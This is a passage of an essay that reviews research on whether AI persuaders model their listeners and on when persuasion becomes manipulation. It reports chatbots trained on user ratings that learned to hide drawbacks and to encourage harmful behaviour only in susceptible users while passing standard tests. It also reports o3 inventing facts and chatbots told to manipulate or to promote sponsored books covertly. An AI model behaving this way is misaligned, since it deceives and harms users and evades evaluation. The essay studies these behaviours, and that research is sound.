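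People sometimes follow a recommendation even when they have good reason not to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked 420 students reasoning questions, then had a language model dispute the correct answer each student was most sure of. The students' confidence in these answers averaged 95 percent. A one-line message that gave the wrong answer without an argument persuaded 17 percent of students, while a conversation persuaded 42 percent. A listener who faces a tie has much less reason to resist than these students did.

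Moore and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that human error doesn't explain o3's success. But the way they built the games makes the result in that row likely no matter how listeners decide.

Suppose the listener starts with C and the persuader wants A. Once she has the two facts the persuader needs, A leads both other proposals by at least one point. Two facts remain, each worth at most one point, and together they must put B ahead of A. B has to gain at least two points on A, so each remaining fact must either help B or hurt A, and neither can help C. That leaves three cases:

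- If both facts help B, A stays ahead of C.
- If one helps B and the other hurts A, A loses one point of a lead over C that was at least one point, so it ends level or better.
- If both hurt A, B must already have been ahead of C. A was ahead of B, so it led C by at least two points, and again ends level or better.

Judged on all nine facts, then, A is never worse for the listener than C. If the bot would have stayed with C, a listener who moved to A scored at least as well as the bot, whether she reasoned her way there or gave in to flattery. She could score worse than the bot only if the persuader had said enough to make the bot choose B, the best proposal for her.

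So the table shows that persuasion in Experiment 2 seldom left listeners worse off than the bot's choice would have. It is weak evidence of how carefully they thought, and rhetoric could still explain the 19 percent of games in which the bot's choice looked better on the facts disclosed. In those games, the listener may have trusted a partner who had more information, picked up a fact that GPT-4o missed, or believed something o3 invented.

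### Persuaders who change what listeners value

A persuader can also win by changing what the listener cares about. In one game about AI policy, a human persuader told a listener that safety could be improved later, and the listener agreed. Moore and colleagues think persuaders in Experiment 3 were probably changing listeners' values, because the gap between real wins and the bot's choices grew from Experiment 2 to Experiment 3, from 34 to 41 points for human persuaders and from 49 to 54 for o3.

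These increases are too small to support strong conclusions. If each game is treated as independent, the standard error of the change is about 7 points for human persuaders and 10 for o3. The researchers also measured people's values in the survey before the game, so the choices could differ from the bot's even if nobody's values had changed. The survey let people say whether they wanted something to increase a little or a lot, but the bot's calculation counted both as one point. Someone who cares a lot about the sea and a little about jobs and energy will often disagree with a bot that weighs all three equally. This may also be why so many first choices seemed not to fit the listener's values.

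Other experiments measured values or moral judgments more directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to shift their ratings of four of these acts. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, ratings rose from about 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later.

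The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Ratings of the comparison acts started near the middle, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, a person can judge one manager less harshly without caring any less about fairness.

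*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured changes in people's values. Talking with a language model for up to ten minutes moved their reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with AI material they couldn't interact with. The model had not named any values or argued for a position. The shift faded quickly, but a brief shift would be enough in MindGames, because the listener chooses as soon as the conversation ends.

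Values can therefore change during a conversation. The researchers would have to repeat the survey after the game to find out whether values changed in Experiment 3.

### The sheer amount of information

o3 wrote long messages. In the hidden condition of Experiment 2 they averaged 254 characters, against 88 for human persuaders, with a limit of 300. It also disclosed about twice as many facts as people did in Experiment 3. Moore and colleagues suggest that human listeners put up with this flood of information and may even have found it persuasive, whereas the bot could turn against the persuader after one wrong fact. The idea fits the research on information density, in which prompts that led models to make more claims were often more persuasive.

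Their own analysis gives it little support. When they controlled for the number of facts disclosed and message length, o3 still had a significant advantage over human persuaders in Experiment 2 (p = 0.007). The number of facts had no detectable link with winning in either experiment. Longer messages were associated with fewer wins in Experiment 2 but had no clear link with winning in Experiment 3.

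This doesn't rule out the explanation. o3 nearly always wrote at length and people rarely did, so the analysis can't easily separate the effect of long messages from that of being o3. A persuader who is losing may also write more. And the count covers only the nine facts in the game. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a listener about artificial reefs, slow turbines, fish-strike rates and a fund for kelp beds, none of which were in the game. Such detail may have impressed listeners, but the analysis measured it only through message length.

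### Is the remainder rhetoric?

Moore and colleagues reason that if persuaders succeeded where the bot would not have been persuaded, they must have used means that don't work on the bot, such as rhetoric. But no experiment varied the rhetoric. The term is a label for whatever the bot's choices don't account for, which also includes ties, trust in a better-informed partner, invented facts and replies to the listener's own objections.

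Some of o3's appeals drew on what the listener said. In one conversation about ocean energy, a listener said ocean health mattered most to them, and o3 immediately presented its proposal as the one that would restore habitats. The transcripts could show how common such replies were. If o3 used the same appeals with listeners who wanted opposite things, that would be good evidence of persuasion by technique.

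The word "rhetoric" may also give the wrong idea of how language models persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared the techniques that people and language models use in everyday conversations. The models relied mainly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people relied more on emotion, other people's testimony and social pressure. Both gave compliments at similar rates. The models' style was far from the appeals to emotion and authority that Moore and colleagues give as examples of rhetoric.

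The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that listeners respond partly to the content of an argument. In early conversations where students weren't told the right answer, a model persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. With one-line messages, being right made no such difference. These comparisons were exploratory, and the students were generally confident on those questions. When students were unsure, the model was about as persuasive whether right or wrong.

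Jones and colleagues also found that GPT-5 succeeded in 83 percent of conversations and human persuaders in 65 percent. These figures include conversations in which the persuader agreed with the listener from the start. GPT-5 probably knew more about the questions, and its messages were about four times as long, so its higher success rate doesn't isolate the effect of rhetoric either. Of the strategies they examined, flattery was most closely associated with success, but persuaders may simply praise listeners who are already starting to agree.

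A more direct test would use a program to reduce each of the persuader's messages to the official facts it contained and a plain request to choose the persuader's proposal. Half of the listeners would see these stripped messages, and the rest would see the originals. If o3 still won about half its games with stripped messages, its facts, ties and the listeners' goodwill would be enough to explain its success. If it won only a few percent, its success would have depended on the removed text, though that text would include invented facts and replies to objections as well as rhetoric.

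### More reflective listeners

Moore and colleagues propose a different experiment that would vary which of the elaboration likelihood model's two routes listeners take. They suspect that humans would persuade the more reflective listeners better than o3 would, because people can work out an argument for a particular listener.

To run it, researchers could randomly assign some listeners to earn a large bonus for a good choice and explain it in writing, and give the others a distracting task. If H and O are the percentages of games won by human persuaders and by o3, the prediction is

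(H − O with reflective listeners) − (H − O with distracted listeners) > 0

Suppose human persuaders won 35 percent of games with distracted listeners and o3 won 50 percent, but both won 40 percent with reflective listeners. The human lead over o3 would rise from −15 points to 0, a 15-point effect in favour of the hypothesis, although people would only have drawn level with o3. The researchers would need about 350 usable games in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Experiments 2 and 3 had 330 usable games combined.

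Existing evidence supports only part of the prediction. Jones and colleagues found that listeners who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting persuasion. This is a correlation, and such people may also know more about science and probability, which could explain their resistance. The finding also doesn't show that models lose more of their persuasiveness with these listeners than human persuaders do.

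*ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models must infer what an imagined listener thinks and write for either a reflective listener or one who relies on cues. Scoring is automatic, so the benchmark can test whether a model fits its message to the listener, but not whether real people change their minds.

The prediction also assumes that human persuaders would use their ability to reason about the listener. In Experiment 3 they asked almost no questions, perhaps because they could win without them. A reflective listener who kept finding fault with a stock argument might make them start asking questions, as the bot did.

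## Can AI systems model a listener when the task or their training requires it?

Moore and colleagues used a version of o3 from April 2025, so their results may not hold for newer models. *MindGames* (2026) describes an arena in which AI agents play several games that test social and strategic reasoning, but it shares only a name with Moore and colleagues' persuasion game and doesn't show whether their results still hold. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, and five other models could make a character believe something without talking the character into it.

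### Arranging what someone sees

Each task gave the model a goal, such as getting Olivia to the cafeteria and the laptop to reception, with Olivia believing the laptop is in the break room. The model could move objects, put them in containers, change their settings and send people from room to room. For this goal, it could take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. The model has to cause a false belief, whereas a child taking the Sally and Anne test predicts where Sally will look because of one.

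Slater and colleagues built 120 goals by combining up to three basic ones. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as giving one person a false belief about what another thinks. They set each goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Of these, 440 required at least one false belief. Each model attempted all 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The models also answered questions about matching stories in which the goal had already been met.

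| | False-belief goals achieved | All questions right about the matching story | True-belief goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| People | 55% | not tested | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | under 1% | 10% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% | 86% |

The middle column covers only the false-belief goals. The last column follows from the variances that Slater and colleagues published.

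GPT-5 was the only model to beat people on false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at answering questions about what characters believed, but could produce those beliefs only about a third of the time. This supports Moore and colleagues' complaint that question-and-answer tests poorly predict whether a model can change what someone thinks.

The two Haiku models did about as well as people at creating true beliefs but failed almost completely at creating false ones. This is probably because everyone starts in the same room and sees whatever happens there, so a model can often create a true belief just by moving things in front of everyone. To create a false belief, it has to decide who must not see a particular step. Success at creating true beliefs is therefore only weak evidence that a model can plan its actions based on what someone else will believe.

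The false-belief results are good evidence that GPT-5 has a causal model of how seeing leads to believing. Any step can undo an earlier one. If Olivia goes back into reception, for example, she sees the laptop and is no longer mistaken. A model that has to achieve several goals at once must therefore keep track of how each step affects each character. GPT-5 still achieved 58 percent of 240 extra goals that combined four or five basic ones. Slater and colleagues caution that it may have used shortcuts. One possible shortcut is to show someone an object, send them away and then move it, which would work for many of the simpler goals.

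GPT-5's lead over people may partly reflect the choice of participants, who were online workers paid a fixed fee and had passed two easy practice tasks. They used a drag-and-drop display because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with the text version that the models received.

GPT-5's success also varied more across settings than people's did. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that models rely on associations between words instead of a single general ability. But on false-belief goals, GPT-5's success rates in the five settings had a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is about what chance alone would produce with 88 goals in each setting. The evidence is a little stronger for true-belief goals, where the standard deviation was about 10 points and chance would produce about 6.

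### Known and hidden beliefs

These tasks are closer to the revealed condition of the persuasion game than to the hidden one. The model has access to what every character has seen since the beginning, so it can infer each character's beliefs without asking. The characters also have no desires and go wherever the model sends them. In the food truck story, Grace had to consider what Harold wanted to eat, but in Slater's version she could have just sent him to the south lot.

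So GPT-5 might still fail in the hidden condition. It might do better than o3, because it did at least as well as the average person in the Battleship experiments. It has done well at finding things out and at changing beliefs, but in separate tasks. Combining the two may not be very difficult, since Moore and colleagues got o1-preview to combine them much more often just by giving it a fixed menu of moves.

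### Inferring the listener first

Developers can also build a persuader that has to infer what the listener thinks before it speaks. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model. They gave it a library of 404 persuasive conversations, with labels for what the listener wanted and believed at each turn and what strategy the persuader used. In a new conversation, the system takes three steps:

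1. It judges whether the listener is unwilling, hesitant or willing, by combining the model's own guess with the labels on the five most similar moments in the library.
2. It shows the model similar moments in which the listener had the same attitude, and the model writes a sentence about what the present listener believes.
3. It finds ten moments that resemble both the situation and the belief, and uses them to help choose one of nine strategies, such as giving an example or asking about the listener's concerns.

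In the first step, the score for each possible attitude d is

score(d) = ½ P(d | model) + ½ P(d | library)

Suppose the model gives "hesitant" a probability of 0.5 and "unwilling" 0.4, while four of the five similar listeners in the library were unwilling and one was hesitant. With the model and the library weighted equally, "unwilling" scores 0.6 and "hesitant" 0.35, so the library changes the prediction from "hesitant" to "unwilling". In the third step, the library's weight is 70 percent.

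With this help, Qwen3-8B identified the listener's attitude correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without it. GPT-5 was correct 72 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B's lead over GPT-5 was much larger for beliefs (55 against 22 percent) and strategies (40 against 23 percent).

Some of that advantage probably comes from learning the annotators' labelling rules. In one conversation, Mary urges John to study online privacy before a job interview, and he replies that he isn't sure how relevant it is. GPT-5 classed him as hesitant, which seems fair, but the correct label was "unwilling" because the annotators counted a listener who expresses only doubts as unwilling. GPT-5 had no examples of that rule to learn from, while the library contained many.

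The strategy scores are even harder to interpret. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the persuader in the recorded conversation did next, whether or not that worked. About 30 percent of the labelled moves in the whole collection were expressions of opinion, so a program that always predicted an opinion would probably have scored higher than GPT-5.

The system represents the listener's desires and beliefs, but it chooses a strategy largely by association, looking up what persuaders did in similar cases. It doesn't predict how this listener would respond to each thing it might say.

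Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers play the listener in live conversations. Five graduate students compared the systems and judged the new one more persuasive than GPT-5 in 43 percent of comparisons and less persuasive in 26 percent. The researchers did not measure whether the volunteers had changed their minds.

### Rewarding a model for persuading

A model can also learn from how listeners respond. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for the results it gets. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests that this training could lead models to discover persuasion methods their developers don't understand.

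*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) combines such training with a model of the listener. The persuader lists three objections that the listener might have, and a small separate classifier estimates from the conversation how far the listener agrees with each. In one example, the persuader argued against the office of US vice-president. The classifier estimated that the listener was fully convinced of the vice-president's value as a diplomat but undecided about the casting vote in the Senate, so the persuader might do better to argue about the vote.

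The reward depends on how much the listener's agreement changes after each message. If it rises from b to a, on a scale from 0 to 1, the persuader earns

(a − b) / (1 − b)

A rise from 0.25 to 0.40 scores 0.2, while an equal rise from 0.80 to 0.95 scores 0.75, because the listener in the second case started closer to the maximum of 1.

All the listeners were language models instructed to disagree at the start. The table shows how far a persuader built from a small Qwen model moved them on a 0–100 scale, averaged over three collections of topics.

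| Listener | No extra training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a listener model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Average | 11.8 | 14.6 | 17.5 |

On average, adding the listener model gained 2.9 points over reinforcement learning alone. It helped with the listener used in training but not with Llama 3.1, perhaps because the classifier had learned from Qwen2.5's answers. With Phi-4, its gain was only slightly larger than the loss from reinforcement learning. A second persuader, built from Llama 3.2, gained 4.8, 1.2 and 1.7 points with the three listeners.

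Two further comparisons suggest that information about the particular listener mattered, and that rough knowledge of which objections the listener held was enough. When Han and colleagues trained the Qwen persuader with the list of objections but no estimates of the listener's agreement, it moved Qwen2.5 by only 11.9 points, compared with 19.2 with the estimates. Replacing the estimates with the listener's actual attitudes raised this only to 19.4 points, even though the classifier was exactly right only 60 percent of the time.

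Models without this training made little use of the same information. The information raised GPT-4o's effect from 10.2 to 11.7 points and left DeepSeek-R1's unchanged at about 11. In contrast, o3 could use such information but failed to obtain it.

These results can't show whether the trained persuader has a causal model of its listener. It may have learned only which replies tend to follow which estimates and earn a reward. The results also don't show that it would persuade people. When experts read 100 of the conversations, their judgments of the simulated listener's final opinion matched its own answer 78 percent of the time. That makes its answers more credible, but a person might have found the same arguments unconvincing.

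### Listeners who weigh evidence differently

A persuader that practises on one kind of simulated listener may do badly with another. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, therefore used equations to create listeners who respond to evidence in different ways. Their persuader is a prosecutor presenting evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and the listener is the court. In one of the models they used, the court's belief in the defendant's guilt changes according to

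new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

where the strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the defendant were guilty than if he were innocent. A court that follows the rules of probability has α and β both equal to 1. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance of guilt, and hears evidence of strength 8. The odds become 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If β is only 0.5, the court gives evidence too little weight and reaches about 41 percent, so the prosecutor needs to present more.

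Large language models could act out such listeners when the researchers put the rule in the prompt, but small models needed extra training. The task requires working out how each piece of evidence would change someone's belief, so success is some evidence of a causal model of the listener, though the researchers supplied the rule.

Small persuaders trained against a variety of these listeners then changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than those trained only against listeners who followed the rules of probability. The advantage held even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. The persuaders may have learned to recognise how a listener was responding and adjust. They may equally have learned arguments that work on almost everyone, which would mean the varied training improved their technique. The average gain is consistent with both explanations. Researchers could test between them by having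 a persuader argue the same case to two different listeners and comparing what it says after their first replies.

### Looking inside the persuader

A model may have information about a listener that does not show in what it says. Researchers can look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact, such as the listener's age or whether she has just been persuaded, from the model's internal activity. If the probe works, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it when choosing what to say. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the activity, for example to resemble that of a conversation with an older listener, and see whether the message changes.

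The classifier in Han and colleagues' system reads the conversation through a separate text encoder, so it is not a probe of the persuader. Its 60 percent accuracy shows that the words of a conversation contain usable clues to the listener's attitudes. When asked for the same estimates, GPT-4o was right 40 percent of the time and the untrained Qwen persuader 22 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Probing these models might show that they had picked up more about the listener than they could report.

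### Learning who is susceptible

In all of these systems, developers set out to make a model persuasive or gave it a belief to produce. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained chatbots only to get good ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they used the best-rated sixteenth as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

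In one set of simulated conversations, users considering something harmful, such as gambling or starting to smoke, asked a chatbot for advice. Users who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and rated the chatbot more highly. Although nobody had told it to persuade users of anything, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

In another set, users who already wanted to do something harmful talked to a chatbot therapist. Susceptible users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, and the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

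Different users rewarded different replies, so the chatbot gained by telling them apart. In the main experiment, it could do this from a written description of each user, which might say that the person was easily convinced.

Williams and colleagues then removed that hint. In one version, half of the users were susceptible, and the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the descriptions of character. This is a clear case of an associative model, because liking red doesn't make anyone susceptible. A user who switched to blue would get better advice without becoming any less susceptible.

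A version in which all users began the same way is harder to interpret. The chatbot could tell them apart only by what they said later in the conversation. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent with the others. It must have picked up something from their replies, but it may have learned that certain phrases go with good ratings or formed some idea of what the user wanted to hear. The percentages alone don't show whether it asked questions to find out.

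Those percentages also depend on how common susceptible users are. If 20 of 1,000 users were susceptible, a chatbot that behaved the same way would give harmful replies to 15 of them and to 196 of the other 980. More than nine in ten harmful replies would then go to people who dislike them, so the training would discourage such replies unless the chatbot found better clues about who is susceptible.

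Ordinary tests can miss behaviour aimed at so few people. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

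## Is persuasion by technique the manipulative kind?

The chatbot that learned to encourage only its susceptible users fitted its replies to the listener, and most people would call its behavior manipulative. A leaflet that gives every patient the same accurate evidence about a vaccine is persuasion by technique, and hardly anyone would object to it. So manipulation must depend on something other than whether the persuader uses a technique or adapts to the listener, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

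### Accounts of manipulation

Many philosophers think manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an attempt to influence a choice manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition allows for degrees, since subliminal advertising would bypass deliberation entirely, while a choice of frame only biases it. Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" vague, and adds that people who have been manipulated often feel betrayed, with good reason.

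*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This separates manipulation from coercion, because people usually know when they are being threatened.

Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation is open. In an example borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see exactly what he is doing and still cancel the trip out of guilt. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That explanation is reasonable when the victim sees through the ploy and ignores it, but not when the ploy works even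 though she sees through it, as it does here.

Robert Noggle argues that influence is manipulative because of the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In 1996 he proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. For example, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him suspicions that Iago knows are baseless. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to include pressure, such as nagging, that leads people to act against their better judgement.

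Klenk looks instead at how the manipulator chooses a method. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones. He doesn't think manipulation in this sense is always wrong, since parents often have to do it with small children.

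Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators can work entirely through good reasoning. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and gives you sound advice until then so that you will believe the lie. But he has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin thinks this person was manipulating you all along, although he gave you only good reasons. You could reply that he was only preparing to manipulate you.

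Another of Gorin's examples is harder to dismiss. A presidential candidate cares only about global warming, but knows that she can't win on it. She learns from pollsters which other policies are popular, argues well for them, and uses her victory to cut emissions, though most of her voters oppose cutting them. Gorin thinks the candidate manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were also the right ones. This is a problem for Sunstein and Noggle, because the voters deliberated properly and reached true beliefs about those policies. Klenk can explain the manipulation more easily, because the candidate would have argued for whatever was popular.

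### Four messages

The table applies each account to the four example messages from the opening section.

| Is it manipulative? | Sunstein | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions figures, for a friend who worries about the climate | No | No | Only if the persuader thinks they mislead | Only if the persuader doesn't care whether they give her a reason |
| The hospital ward, for a man whose father died of a heart attack | Probably | If he doesn't notice how it works on him | If the persuader thinks the fear is out of proportion | If the persuader doesn't care whether the fear points to a real risk |
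| Thirty statistics, for everyone | Only if they swamp the listener | If the persuader relies on their number to impress people unnoticed | If the persuader thinks they mislead | If the persuader chose them only because numbers impress people |
| "Only three places left", for everyone | Probably | If readers don't notice its pull | If there are plenty of places | If the persuader would have written it anyway |

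On all of these accounts, persuasion by technique can be free of manipulation, and persuasion by reasoning about the listener can be manipulative. Sunstein's answers depend mostly on whether the listener gets to reason about the message. The other answers depend on what the persuader hides, believes or cares about, which can make either kind of persuasion manipulative.

Technique comes closest to counting as manipulation under Klenk's account. Someone who uses a rhetorical device because it tends to work may never have asked whether it gives the listener a reason. But a doctor who writes one leaflet for ten thousand strangers can still care whether the evidence in it gives them a reason to be vaccinated. A developer who rewards a model only for changing minds is training it to be indifferent, in Klenk's sense, to whether it gives listeners a reason, even if the model also estimates what each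 listener thinks.

### Using what the listener has revealed

Suppose the daughter who wants her father to move into the flat asks him about it and learns that he is afraid of being lonely. She could mention the neighbours' Friday dinners. She could also tell him, every time she visits, about old men who died alone and lay undiscovered for weeks. Both approaches rely on the same question and the same inference, but the dinners give him a reason to expect less loneliness in the flat, while the stories increase his fear until he gives in.

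Knowing the listener can also help a persuader choose a technique. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor has decided not to give a 90-year-old woman a costly treatment, but knows she insists on anything that might prolong her life. He tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she "refuses" it. Gorin also imagines a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make the choice she would endorse when well. Gorin thinks this is also manipulation, but not wrong.

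Moral reframing raises a different worry, that persuaders may offer reasons they don't accept themselves. Gorin describes a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal democratic persuasion forbid appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept. Those conditions would rule out much moral reframing, and they seem too strict. A vegan who cares only about animals can honestly tell a friend about the emissions from beef, because the emissions are real and the friend cares about them. The candidate does something worse, because he lets voters think he shares their faith.

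Susser and colleagues distinguish biases that affect most people, such as framing effects, from the fears, hopes and money troubles of a particular person. They worry that companies that collect personal data can find and exploit both. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never targeted advertisements this way.

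### True facts, carefully chosen

A persuader can also mislead without saying anything false. In the school-meals game from MindGames, the persuader wins by hiding the advantages of proposal B from the bot. The bot then chooses A, which suits it better than C but less well than B. The task is designed to measure planning theory of mind, but it rewards persuaders for withholding what the listener would most want to know.

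This case is difficult for each account. In his paper, Sunstein says that it is hard to complain of manipulation when someone is just providing the facts. But he allows in a footnote that a label may manipulate shoppers by fixing their attention on one real feature of a food, such as genetically modified ingredients. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he lists hiding crucial information among the ways to manipulate. Yet the bot deliberates perfectly on the information it has, so it's unclear how the persuader failed to engage its deliberation. Susser and colleagues' definition fits only in part. The persuader conceals something, but ignorance of a fact is not obviously a weakness in how someone makes decisions.

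The answer is clearer on Noggle's account, because the bot now believes that A is best and the persuader knows it isn't. But the bot was already mistaken when it preferred C, and its new belief is less mistaken.

On Klenk's account, persuasion is manipulative only if the persuader is indifferent to whether her method reveals reasons. The two facts she discloses here are real reasons to prefer A to C, and she had to give reasons because nothing else persuades this bot. Klenk imagines a manipulator who thinks he would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. This persuader would not have, because the method would then have failed. But she cares about giving reasons only because they work, and it isn't clear whether that counts as indifference.

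Everyone who persuades has to leave something out, so banning the selection of facts would ban all persuasion. Whether a selection is manipulative probably depends largely on what the listener has been led to expect. A juror knows that the prosecutor argues one side and the defence will argue the other. A father who asks his daughter to tell him everything about the flat expects to hear about the separate entrance as well as the dinners.

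### Do manipulative cues persuade?

A message can be manipulative without changing anyone's mind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether messages were manipulative separately from whether they changed minds. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

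Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards, while the rest talked with the model, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told one version of the model to use particular manipulative cues and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

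The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model checked the policy conversations and found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of responses from the version told to use them and in 8.8 percent of responses from the other version. If cues appeared independently from one response to the next, a conversation with five responses would contain at least one about 84 percent of the time with the version told to use them and 37 percent of the time with the other.

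This large difference in cues did not reliably produce a difference in persuasion. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on three of the four measures and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the version told to manipulate strengthened the existing leanings of more people, but it did not significantly change how many switched sides or staked their bonus. On health supplements, it did get more people to switch.

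People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations are a poor guide to what works, since the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

The count of cues also only partly matches what philosophers mean by manipulation. It would include an appeal to an entirely justified fear, which Noggle would not call manipulative, but miss a model that used what someone had just said to decide which inconvenient fact to leave out. Since both versions had a goal that participants didn't know about, Susser and colleagues might suspect manipulation even in responses with no cues.

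### Selling sponsored books

A shopping experiment shows how much a persuader can achieve by describing some options better than others. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Some people used a search page, and others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

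| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

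The last column counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The labels and warning together lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The researchers also tested the labelled and unlabelled chatbots in separate studies a few weeks apart. So labels may help a little, but they clearly left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

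It therefore didn't need to hide its purpose to be persuasive. When the researchers told it to hide that purpose, it became less persuasive, largely because it toned down its methods. But the labels only showed people which books the chatbot was promoting, not how it promoted them. It described the other books flatly or with caveats, and wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't treat the chatbot's statements as a sales pitch.

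The chatbot told to promote books also tailored its descriptions to the reader, 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this, and the link was stronger when it played down the alternatives. The chatbot chose its own methods in each conversation, so these links may not be causal. Still, it used information from readers to sell them books that the researchers had picked at random, which is close to what Klenk means by indifference.

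Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, and by one point in the search group. The five-point drop is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book, so some people may have felt the betrayal that Sunstein describes, but most still kept it.

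### Techniques and vulnerabilities in European law

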